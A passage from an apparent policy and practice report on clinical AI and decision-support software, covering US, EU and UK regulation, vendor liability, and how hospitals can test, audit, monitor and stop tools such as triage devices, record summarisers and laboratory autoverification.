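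The FDA says summaries such as discharge papers can be exempt. Its two examples are software that suggests assessments before discharge and software that gathers possible care instructions for a clinician to assemble. Neither writes an account of the hospital stay. A language model that condenses hundreds of notes into a narrative does considerably more, so a vendor that calls such a product exempt is relying on its own interpretation.

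The draft radiology summary falls under enforcement discretion, so the FDA doesn't intend to apply device requirements to it. To qualify, the software must work from the radiologist's own findings and base its recommendation on clinical guidelines, and a professional must review, revise and finalise the text. If the software also finds or measures anything in the image, the FDA will regulate it. The Singapore tool turned an AI's findings into a draft report, so the FDA would probably regulate it.

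The criteria fit laboratory middleware less well, because releasing a result isn't a recommendation about treatment. A learned model that uses raw analyser signals would probably fail the first criterion, whereas a rule that checks finished numbers might not. The FDA's examples of exempt software also include an alert advising a doctor to cancel a duplicate test. Vancouver's middleware goes further than that example by cancelling the test automatically.

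### Reviewing what isn't on the screen

Links to source notes don't show what a summary left out, and the FDA's wording leaves unclear whether a summary with omissions meets the fourth criterion.

The FDA mentions omissions twice. Under the second criterion, it expects outside sources to be accurate, reliable and "not omitting material information". Under the fourth, it says recommendations should be based on "inputs that do not omit material information". Both phrases describe what goes into the software. If a tool never reads the portal message in which the woman on warfarin mentions her worsening headache, its input omits material information. But if it reads the message and drops the headache while condensing the record, its input is complete even though the doctor still doesn't learn about the headache.

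One could read the fourth criterion more broadly, as requiring software to show facts that count against its suggestion. A doctor can hardly review the basis for "likely urinary infection" without the facts that point to a bleed, and the FDA asks vendors to show "knowns/unknowns". A careful vendor would follow this reading, but the vendor decides which facts are material, and no regulator checks that decision before an exempt product goes on sale. Vendors make the same judgement when they follow the FDA's advice to avoid information overload by putting the most relevant information first.

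The FDA defines automation bias as "the propensity of humans to over-rely on a suggestion from an automated system". A doctor who doesn't order a head scan because an automated summary left out the patient's headache makes what the FDA calls an error of omission.

The FDA guards against automation bias mainly by refusing the exemption to software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision". It reasons that the professional is "unlikely to have sufficient time to independently review the basis" for the recommendation. But a doctor at a routine visit may also have only five minutes to check a summary against a record of 300 notes, so for summaries the length of the record matters as much as the urgency of the decision.

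Whether regulators review a product also depends on the vendor's stated purpose. The FDA accepts software that ranks diagnostic tests by a patient's symptoms, if the use isn't time-critical. A vendor could describe its product as a tool for assessing confusion in older people without mentioning emergencies. An emergency doctor might then use it for the woman on warfarin and see a urine culture ranked first and a head CT sixth.

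The FDA's guidance says some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their software meets the fourth criterion, which requires that clinicians be able to independently review the basis for its recommendations. A vendor could remove one important fact from each of several summaries and count how many clinicians notice. If most don't, it would be hard to argue that the software meets the criterion.

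### Arguments over the 2026 guidance

The FDA made its larger revision on 6 January 2026, when it replaced its 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that it imposed conditions the statute doesn't contain and held back useful software.

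The most important change is enforcement discretion for software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. A practical argument for it is that if vendors can avoid regulation only by offering a list, they have a reason to add a second option that no doctor should choose. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the revision incremental, which seems fair, since software that analyses images or raises sepsis alarms is still a device.

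However, a single recommendation gives the doctor nothing to compare it with, and the vendor decides that no other option is appropriate. For example, the FDA describes software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. The patient's other drugs are not among those inputs, so the software could recommend an antibiotic that makes the woman on warfarin bleed. A separate interaction alert might catch the error, if the doctor hasn't grown used to dismissing such alerts.

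### What clearance of a triage device covers

The FDA created a category for AI triage devices in an order dated 13 February 2018 and later added it to the federal regulations (FDA, 2020). The devices are in class II, the middle of three risk classes. A vendor normally gets clearance by showing that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

The definition, which Innolitics reproduces, limits these devices to notifying named clinicians that an urgent image is available. They may not mark a location in the original image or remove cases from the reading queue. They run in parallel with standard care, which remains the default for every case. A product that outlines a suspected bleed, or lets radiologists skip scans it classifies as normal, needs a different clearance. A hospital that uses a triage device to decide which scans to leave unread is using it outside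 this definition.

According to FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software*, vendors must report the software's diagnostic accuracy in testing, with confidence intervals, and break the results down by factors such as lesion type, disease stage and imaging equipment. They must also report "triage effectiveness"; the regulation gives the example of a shorter time until particular clinicians review the prioritised images.

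Vendors often report how long the software takes to send its notification. If the notification takes three minutes and the radiologist opens the scan 30 minutes after that, the patient has waited 33 minutes. The software's effect on waiting times depends on staffing and how busy the list is, so a clearance study can't measure it for every hospital. The listed requirements also don't cover patients whose condition the device misses or doesn't target, and who may wait longer.

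The accuracy figures also need careful reading. Suppose a vendor tests its software on 300 scans, half of them with a bleed. At a hospital where bleeds are rarer, a smaller share of its flags will be correct. If 20 of the 150 scans with bleeds showed only a subdural bleed and the software caught 12 of them, its true sensitivity for that group could be anywhere from about 39% to 78%.

### The end of AI disclosures in certified records

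US software that did not undergo FDA review still had to meet another federal requirement if it was part of a certified record system. ONC, the federal health IT office, runs the certification programme. Vendors join voluntarily, but hospitals need certified software to avoid Medicare payment cuts. Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that 99% of hospitals had certified software in 2024.

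A 2024 rule gave vendors of these systems until the end of that year to provide users with "source attributes", or facts about each decision support tool. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists the intended use, out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of the training and test data, a set of facts often called a model card. ONC told clinicians to ask their hospital and vendor to "show me the source attributes!" in *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024).

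In December 2025 ONC proposed to drop the model card requirements. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports more than 6,400 public comments on the wider proposal, including one from the American Hospital Association asking ONC to keep the decision support requirements as they were. ONC still dropped the model card requirements in its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), which it published on 28 October 2026. The change takes effect on 28 December. ONC had planned to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria, but it removed 14 and revised seven, including the one that contained the model card requirements.

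According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, ONC also removed the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools and weakened the requirement for user-centred design. Vendors had to test finished functions with users and report the results, but now they only have to attest that they meet the requirement. ONC kept separate criteria for quality management and accessible design.

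ONC dropped the source attributes because developers said most clinical users didn't engage with them. That is plausible, but developers also bore the cost of providing the attributes, and clinicians aren't the only people who read them. A pharmacist on an approval committee who learns that a model was trained only on adults can stop a hospital from using it on children. Hospitals might also have learned from a description of the training data that Epic's first sepsis model was trained using billing codes. But disclosure doesn't make a model accurate, so hospitals still have to test it.

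The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), written before the final rule, reports warnings that the change would end the only federal transparency requirement for clinical AI inside certified records. Hospitals and clinicians also objected that they would have to vet the software themselves, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). The government expects the whole rule to save more than $1.5 billion. But ONC assumes that developers will spend their savings on innovation instead of cutting prices, so hospitals may have to check more software without paying less for it.

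The change also covers prompts based on fixed rules, for which the source attributes included the developer and the source of funding. After the Practice Fusion case, hospitals have good reason to want both. Vendors can still provide this information, and those that claim the FDA exemption should provide much of it to meet the fourth criterion. ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule.

### The European Union

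EU law has no equivalent of the fourth US criterion. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software is a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is normally in class IIa or higher, and an independent organisation called a notified body must assess it. A treatment list that is exempt in the US because doctors can review its basis could therefore need outside assessment in the EU. Some older software can stay on sale under transitional rules until the end of 2028.

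The In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation covers software that interprets laboratory tests. EU guidance generally doesn't treat an ordinary laboratory information system as a device, but an added module that interprets results may be one. A hospital laboratory that builds and uses its own device is exempt from most of the regulation if it meets certain conditions, including having a suitable quality system.

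The AI Act adds a second set of duties. It doesn't cover software that only carries out rules written by people, such as a fixed autoverification rule. A learned model that verifies results is an AI system, and an AI system is high-risk if it is a medical or in vitro diagnostic device that needs a notified body's assessment. The Act separately lists software that triages emergency patients as high-risk.

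The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The device regulations continue to apply.

Once the EU duties apply, vendors must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias. Hospitals must assign trained overseers, follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs. The FDA uses automation bias to decide which software to regulate, whereas the EU requires vendors and hospitals to guard against it in software it already regulates.

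### The United Kingdom

In Great Britain, too, whether software counts as a medical device depends on its intended medical purpose. In 2025 NHS England published guidance on ambient scribes, which turn recorded consultations into notes. NHS England considers products that only transcribe unlikely to be devices, but those that generate summaries likely to be devices, and it expects the summarising products to be registered in at least class I. The guidance covers spoken consultations, so it applies to chart summaries only by analogy. Class I registration also offers limited reassurance, because the manufacturer normally declares the product's compliance itself.

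The NHS in England has two clinical safety standards that apply to health software whether or not it is a medical device. DCB0129 is for manufacturers and DCB0160 is for the organisations that use their products. Manufacturers and user organisations must each appoint a clinical safety officer, who is a registered clinician, and keep a log of hazards and the steps taken to control them. This approach suits omissions better than the US test does, because a hospital can record "summary leaves out a recent head injury" as a hazard and then has to decide how likely and how serious it is and what to do about it. But the standards only help with hazards that somebody thinks of, and they don't set a maximum error rate.

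### Who is responsible when a patient is harmed

Clearance determines what a vendor may sell, but not who must compensate an injured patient. In the US, a patient can usually sue the doctor or hospital for negligence, and may be able to sue the vendor over a defective product. A court would probably ask whether the doctor acted reasonably with the information available. If a summary left out the headache, the vendor may argue that it instructed doctors to check the record, and the doctor may respond that the vendor sold the product as a way to avoid that work.

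The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes claims against vendors easier. It treats software as a product, and a patient harmed by a defect doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the AI Act, a hospital can take on a vendor's duties, for example if it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk.

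Contracts between vendors and hospitals govern much of what regulators don't review. In its article on the final rule, Legal 500 advises US providers to review their licence and service agreements, because many things that certification used to guarantee will now depend on those agreements. A hospital could require the vendor to keep supplying the source attributes, to give notice before changing a model or prompt, and to report serious errors found at other hospitals. It should also watch for a clause that makes clinicians responsible for checking every output. If they don't have time to do so, the clause shifts blame to them without reducing the risk to patients.

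## Testing before use and monitoring afterwards

A good contract helps, but a hospital still has to find out how the software behaves on its own patients. The hospital can start by listing every point where software affects what clinicians see, writing down what could go wrong at each one, and naming an owner. It can then run the software in silent mode, release it in stages, and monitor it, having decided in advance when to switch it off.

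### The hazard log

A hazard log lists what could go wrong and what the hospital does about it. One way to write it is to follow a patient like the woman on warfarin from her first blood tube to her discharge summary, and stop wherever software hides, orders, escalates, condenses or proposes something. The log might begin like this:

| What the software does | Hazard | Owner | Test that could reveal it |
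|---|---|---|---|
| Releases results | A false potassium reaches the ward | Laboratory specialist | Random checks of released results |
| Orders scans | A bleed without a flag waits at the back | Radiologist | Waiting times of missed and untargeted cases |
| Raises sepsis alerts | The alert comes after the doctor has acted | Senior ward nurse | Alerts per shift and hours of warning |
| Summarises the record | The summary leaves out the headache | Emergency physician | Comparison with a list of facts fixed in advance |
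| Suggests tests | Doctors pick the urine culture because it is first | Emergency physician | The same options in a different order |

Each hazard should describe something that could happen to a patient, because a statement such as "the model may be inaccurate" is too vague to test. The owner also needs the authority to stop the software. The clinical owners of a model of hospital stays had this authority in *Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI* (2025). An owner who works only on weekdays needs a deputy with the same authority at night and on weekends.

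### A test for each function

To check released results, the laboratory gives a specialist a random mixture of released and held results without saying which are which. A specialist who knows the middleware has passed a result may look at it less carefully.

Mastrianni and colleagues measure waiting time from when a scan enters the queue to when a clinician first opens it, but the Chicago department had no record of when radiologists opened scans. A hospital should therefore ask for this record before it buys a ranking tool. The hospital can then report separate waits for flagged cases, cases whose target condition the device missed, and urgent conditions that no device looks for. The final reports show which scans belong in each group.

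The hospital counts how many alerts each nurse receives per shift and how many hours pass between the first alert and the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test.

The hospital can test a summary against a list of key facts fixed in advance, as Stanford did, but a clinician should compile the list from the whole record before seeing the summary. The test should include patients whose important facts are in unusual places, such as a physiotherapist's note or a portal message. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes how twenty clinicians wrote similar lists for Hyperscribe, a tool that turns recorded visits into chart entries. They needed a median of 18 minutes per case, so lists for 50 patients would take about 15 hours. But they saw several of the tool's drafts before writing their lists,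 so they could easily have overlooked a fact that every draft left out.

Published results can't replace this local test. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of medical summarisation. Only two of those studies tested the software on data from elsewhere, and only one analysed the risks to patients.

To test a list of suggestions, the hospital gives two groups of clinicians the same invented case with the options in different orders. Suppose 60% order a head CT when it is listed first and 35% when it is listed sixth. Position would then change the decision for about one clinician in four, and the hospital needs a good reason for the order it chooses.

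### Silent mode

Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, has a model that predicts how long heart patients will stay. For six months in 2024, the hospital ran it in silent mode, hidden from staff. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes how the hospital stored the predictions for 1,052 admissions and compared them with the actual stays month by month. Monthly figures can show a decline in accuracy that a single overall figure would hide.

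*Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues that found no formal guidance on silent trials, so each hospital has to decide how long its trial should run. The number of patients with the target condition matters more than the number of weeks. To estimate a sensitivity of about 80% to within 10 percentage points, a hospital needs about 60 such patients. If 5% of its patients develop sepsis, it will have enough after about 1,200 patients. For a condition that affects 3 in 1,000 patients, it will need about 20,000.

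A silent trial also shows how many alerts staff would receive and whether the data arrive in time. If the software ranks a list, the hospital can record the position each case would have had and estimate the waits with a queue simulation. But staff don't see the output, so a silent trial can't reveal alert fatigue or automation bias. It also can't test a preselected drug or quantity, which has an effect only by influencing the person who sees it.

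The hospital must also decide what to do if the hidden output shows a bleed that staff have missed. Leaving the patient untreated to protect an experiment would be hard to justify. Someone can compare the output with the final reports every day and phone the doctor about any serious disagreement. This hardly affects the measurements, because the reports are already complete.

### Releasing in stages

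*Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Duke released Scout, its record search and summary tool, in stages over ten months. In September 2025, Duke began the randomised trial and a limited launch to 213 people who had worked with the developers. Specialty groups joined in 2026, while the security office tested whether Scout could leak patient data. On 9 July, Duke opened Scout to 8,306 accounts, whose holders first had to take a course lasting about 11 minutes.

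The slow start gave Duke time to find two faults. In April, clinicians testing a discharge summary prompt noticed that the model sometimes misread doses described in words and added them up wrongly. The totals looked plausible, so only people who knew how clinicians write such notes could spot the error. The developers told the model to copy medication text word for word and never to calculate a dose. In May, they found that if part of a search failed, Scout could in principle write an answer without any evidence. They moved the evidence check to just before the final answer, and now run two tests before every release to check that the fault hasn't returned. Deliberate testing revealed both faults, although more than 200 people already had access to Scout.

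The number of weekly users then rose from 317 to 1,299 in two weeks, so any fault that Duke had missed would have reached about four times as many people. A hospital should therefore have more people checking outputs in the weeks after a wide release than before it.

Duke also asks for more evidence as more people use a saved prompt. A clinician can save one for personal use without further testing, but must check the output each time. To share it with up to about five people, the local team must show a success rate above 85% for accuracy, completeness and relevance on at least five patients. With exactly five patients, all must pass, and even then the true failure rate could be as high as 45%. This test can catch obvious faults but not occasional ones. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated the thresholds. By the end of the study, users had run 752 saved prompts,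 only two of which had approval for the whole health system.

A hospital can learn more from a staged release if it chooses the first wards at random, as the SCREEN trial did, because the remaining wards then provide a fair comparison. Volunteers are easier to recruit, but they tend to be more enthusiastic and may check the output more carefully than later users.

### Three hundred scans without a miss

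Once a tool is in use, the hospital needs to regularly audit the cases it ranks low. Suppose a radiologist carefully re-reads 300 randomly chosen unflagged scans, without seeing the original reports, and finds nothing urgent. If 1% of unflagged scans contained an urgent finding, the chance of drawing 300 without one would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The hospital can therefore be 95% confident that less than about 1% of unflagged scans contain an urgent finding.

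At 20,000 unflagged scans a year, a rate of 1% would still mean 200 patients with a missed urgent finding. The true number may be much lower, but the audit can't show that. To estimate the upper limit for any clean audit, divide 3 by the number of cases:

| Clean scans in the audit | Upper limit on the miss rate | Most misses a year among 20,000 | Reading time at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
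| 100 | 3% | 590 | 8 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 200 | 25 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 60 | 83 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 | 250 hours |

This miss rate is a share of all unflagged scans, so it can be very low even if the software misses many bleeds. In Geneva, 53 (3%) of the 1,773 unflagged scans showed a bleed, and an audit of 300 of them would have found about nine. If the same software were used where only 2% of scans show a bleed, the miss rate would be about 0.3%. An audit of 300 unflagged scans would then have a better than one in three chance of finding no missed bleeds, even though the software would still miss one bleed in six.

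A clean audit is also weak evidence about small groups. If only 30 of the 300 scans come from patients under 40, the upper limit for those patients is about 10%. To lower it to 1%, the hospital needs 300 scans from that group alone. The hospital can also sample extra scans from patients for whom a miss would be most dangerous, such as older people on anticoagulants, but it should report those results separately because these scans don't represent the whole list.

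The hospital could spread the audit over a year, at 25 scans a month. But if a software update in November causes new misses, only about 50 of the 300 scans will come from after the update, so the hospital would also need an extra sample after each major change.

Where radiologists still read every scan, the hospital can first compare all final reports with the software's flags, which costs little. This misses bleeds that both the radiologist and the software overlooked. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that this comparison is impossible if software clears normal X-rays without a radiologist, and suggests that radiologists report a random selection of them.

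### Why flagged cases give too good a picture

A hospital that monitors only flagged cases, which clinicians have already looked at, can overestimate the software's sensitivity because it may not learn about the cases the software missed. Suppose the software flags 60 of 100 bleeds, and the hospital hears about only five of the other 40 because those patients came back. Its records contain 65 known bleeds, 60 of them flagged, so the sensitivity appears to be 92% instead of 60%.

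The share of alerts that are correct can also rise while the software misses more patients. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, raising the alert threshold increased that share from 30% to 51% but doubled the number of missed patients. A hospital that monitored only the alerts would have recorded an improvement.

### Fewer ratings as use became routine in Brussels

Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a teaching hospital in Brussels, added a language model to its record system that answers questions and writes summaries. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, counted how often users rated its answers. In a one-month pilot, 28 senior physicians rated 47 of 815 answers, or 5.8%. The hospital then opened the assistant to all physicians, nurses and students. Over the next five months, 1,028 people used it and gave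 190 ratings, covering less than 1% of the answers.

Users sent about 20,000 messages in those five months. If 3% of the answers left out something important, that would be about 600 answers. If users rated these as rarely as other answers, the hospital would have heard about at most six of them. People are probably more willing to rate a bad answer, but they have to notice the problem first, and omissions are hard to notice.

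The ratings were still useful. Omission was the most common reason pilot physicians gave for a negative rating. One physician wrote that the assistant seemed to have access to imaging reports but not pathology, and the team traced an omission to pathology results that the system had not indexed correctly. That fault could have affected every patient with a biopsy, so a single comment was worth investigating. But a hospital can't conclude from a lack of such comments that nothing is wrong.

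Positive ratings can also mislead. One physician in the pilot gave an answer a thumbs up but commented that it had not accurately reported an eye muscle operation. A dashboard that counts thumbs-up ratings would record this answer as a success. Griot and colleagues suggest reviewing a random sample of conversations and using a second model to look for unsafe answers.

How much clinicians edit an AI draft also doesn't show whether its advice was right. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, physicians at a large hospital used the AI draft for 58% of 919 replies. When they kept a large part of it, the final message had 86% of its words in common with the draft. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* similarly warns that frequent agreement with a risk score may reflect over-reliance.

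Hyperscribe's developers report that the share of user feedback reporting errors fell from 79% to 30% in about three months as they fixed faults. The fixes probably explain part of the drop, but there were only 107 comments, and clinicians who have given up on a tool also stop complaining about it.

AHRQ suggests that hospitals add categories for AI to their incident forms, so that staff don't record a delayed diagnosis as human error without checking what the software had shown.

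### Changes to the software and to the data

A hospital may approve one version of a tool and be using another a month later. Shah and colleagues, several of whom work for Hyperscribe's vendor, ran seven versions of the tool on the same 823 cases and scored the notes against the clinicians' criteria. The first four versions differed in their prompts and structure, and their median scores were all about 84%. When the vendor switched to newer language models, the median rose to 95%. The largest improvement therefore came from the companies that supply the language models, and another update from them could make the notes worse.

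Clinicians took 919 hours to prepare the criteria, but repeating the test cost about $3,600 in computing for each version. A hospital with a fixed set of cases can afford to repeat the test after every update. It should check the lowest-scoring notes as well as the median, since a quarter of the notes from the newer models still scored about 80% or less. At Saint-Luc in Brussels, a group of physicians tries each new model before everyone else gets it, and the hospital can trace every answer to the version that produced it.

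Some changes don't look like new versions. Between May and July 2026, Duke replaced the option to search a patient's whole record with a two-year limit. Searches of the whole record had a median cost of $1.51, compared with $0.13 for searches of the past 30 days, so the limit saves money. But a summary may now leave out a severe drug reaction if the only mention of it is in a note from three years ago. A hospital that had tested Scout on whole records would need to repeat its omission test with the new limit. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends considering a new validation after any change to models, prompts, knowledge sources, interfaces or permissions.

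The data can also change while the software stays the same. Carobene and colleagues explain that laboratories report D-dimer, a substance measured in blood to check for clots, in two kinds of unit that differ roughly twofold. If a laboratory switches to a test that uses the other unit and nobody updates the software, the same blood could appear to contain twice as much D-dimer. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* recommends watching for shifts in the incoming data and in the share of missing values, which may reveal such a fault before patients' outcomes do.

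When a hospital has several tools, a change to one can affect another. If the laboratory's middleware starts holding more blood counts for review, a sepsis score that uses them will rise later. Testing each tool separately might miss a fault that appears only when one tool uses another's output, so after each change the hospital can run a few invented patients through all the tools together. One could be a confused woman on warfarin with a high INR, whose portal message mentions a worsening headache. The tester would check when her INR appears, whether the summary includes the headache, and how far down the order screen the head CT is.

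### What monitoring at Mayo Clinic caught

Mayo Clinic's radiology department has put 17 of its own AI tools into use, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. They outline organs, measure them or improve images, but do not rank worklists. Each tool starts with a limited rollout, in which the team checks that the right images reach it and volunteer radiologists try it on live cases. Since 2024, the department has monitored these tools with automatic alerts for technical failures, weekly counts and an annual review of each tool (Cook, Klug and colleagues, *State of the AI*, 2026).

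The weekly counts showed that two tools had stopped running. The count for one, which maps nerve fibres in the brain, fell to zero because the text label on the images had changed and the routing rules no longer recognised them. The other, which outlines the prostate, stopped after changes to the department's computer systems, and the department retired it because another tool already did the same job. Before this monitoring began, radiologists often had to report missing results themselves. If an AI triage device for bleeds stopped running, the fault would be harder to notice, because the list would look like one without any bleeds.

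Counting how often users accepted or rejected results also revealed a new user's mistake. This person wanted the results of a kidney stone tool but had also been acting on those of a body composition tool, which appeared in the same list. Testing each tool separately would not have revealed the mistake. The team improved its training material.

With a tool that outlines arteries in the head and neck, specialists took a median of 19 minutes to prepare the images, compared with 44 minutes without it. During 2024, the tool failed more and more often. The individual error reports seemed unrelated, and only the annual review showed that the failures came from the large images and thin slices that some new scanners produced. The department stopped sending such images to the tool while it developed a new model. The failure rate then fell, partly because the tool no longer handled the difficult scans.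 A hospital should therefore report how many patients a tool leaves out as well as how often it fails.

Mayo's automatic checks mostly detect missing output. The department still depends on people to notice when an organ is outlined in the wrong place and to correct the outline or report the error.

Many hospitals do less. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored AI after introducing it in 2024, most of them without continuous checks for changes in performance. In *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, a chief medical informatics officer at a large academic centre recalled that "we weren't monitoring anything" about five years earlier, and that the centre began with one check a year. Mayo's experience with the artery tool shows how long a fault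 can last between reviews.

### A record of what the clinician saw

To investigate a delay or a missed diagnosis, the hospital has to reconstruct what the clinician saw on the screen. A display log records the software version, the data the software used, the score or text it produced, the case's place in the list, and when the case appeared and when someone opened it. For suggestions, the log records the options, their order and any that were already ticked. It should also record cases where the software produced no result.

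Suppose the woman's scan waited two hours. The device may have missed the bleed, flagged it but left the scan queued behind ten false alarms, or never received the images. The final report would look the same in each case, but the hospital would need to fix a different problem. The log also preserves the scores and queue positions that developers need to keep the tool's influence out of later training data.

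Duke logs every run of a saved prompt with its answer and citations. If the dose error had reached the wards, the hospital could have searched the logs for the affected answers and contacted the doctors who had read them. Such logs contain patient data, so the hospital also has to decide who may read them and how long to keep them.

### Stopping the software and working without it

A hospital should write its conditions for stopping a tool before the tool goes live, while nobody depends on it. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* recommends suspending a system when required inputs are missing or its performance falls outside limits set in advance. Audit limits have to allow for chance. Suppose the hospital accepts two missed urgent findings per 1,000 unflagged scans. At that rate, almost half of all audits of 300 scans would find at least one miss, but only about 2% would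 find three or more. The hospital should therefore review each missed case and, if an audit finds three or more, stop the tool while its owner investigates.

Each function needs its own fallback. A worklist can return to order of arrival, and a laboratory that uses a learned model can keep its old rules ready. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* describes a health app whose algorithm crashed during its daily update. The app continued with the previous rules until the update succeeded the next day. This works well if the old rules are safe, but it would not if the hospital had stopped the tool because those rules were wrong.

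Losing autoverification would be harder to manage. The Vancouver middleware automatically releases 97.2% of plain blood counts, so without autoverification staff would have to check about 36 times as many. The laboratory can't keep that many staff in reserve, so its plan has to specify which tests and wards come first, who phones critical results, and when to tell doctors to order only urgent tests.

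Staff also have to notice when the software stops working. If a sepsis alert fails at 2 am, staff see no alerts, just as they would on a night when no patient triggered one. In another app trial, the algorithm worked correctly, but another part of the system sent some participants blank schedules, and staff discovered this only because very few prompts were appearing. To detect a failed sepsis alert, a hospital can send a fictional patient with obvious sepsis through the system every few hours and have the technical team notified automatically if no alert appears.

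A fallback plan also depends on staff still being able to do the work without the software. AHRQ notes that pilots lost manual skills after autopilots arrived, and a technologist who started after the middleware was installed may never have checked a full day's results without it. The hospital can hold regular sessions without the software, with a second person checking the work, and record speed and accuracy each time. The Geneva residents found 96.4% of bleeds without seeing any AI output. If residents at a hospital that uses such software start at a similar level but later find only 90% in these sessions, they need more practice without it. Until they get that practice, the department needs extra senior cover whenever the software is down.
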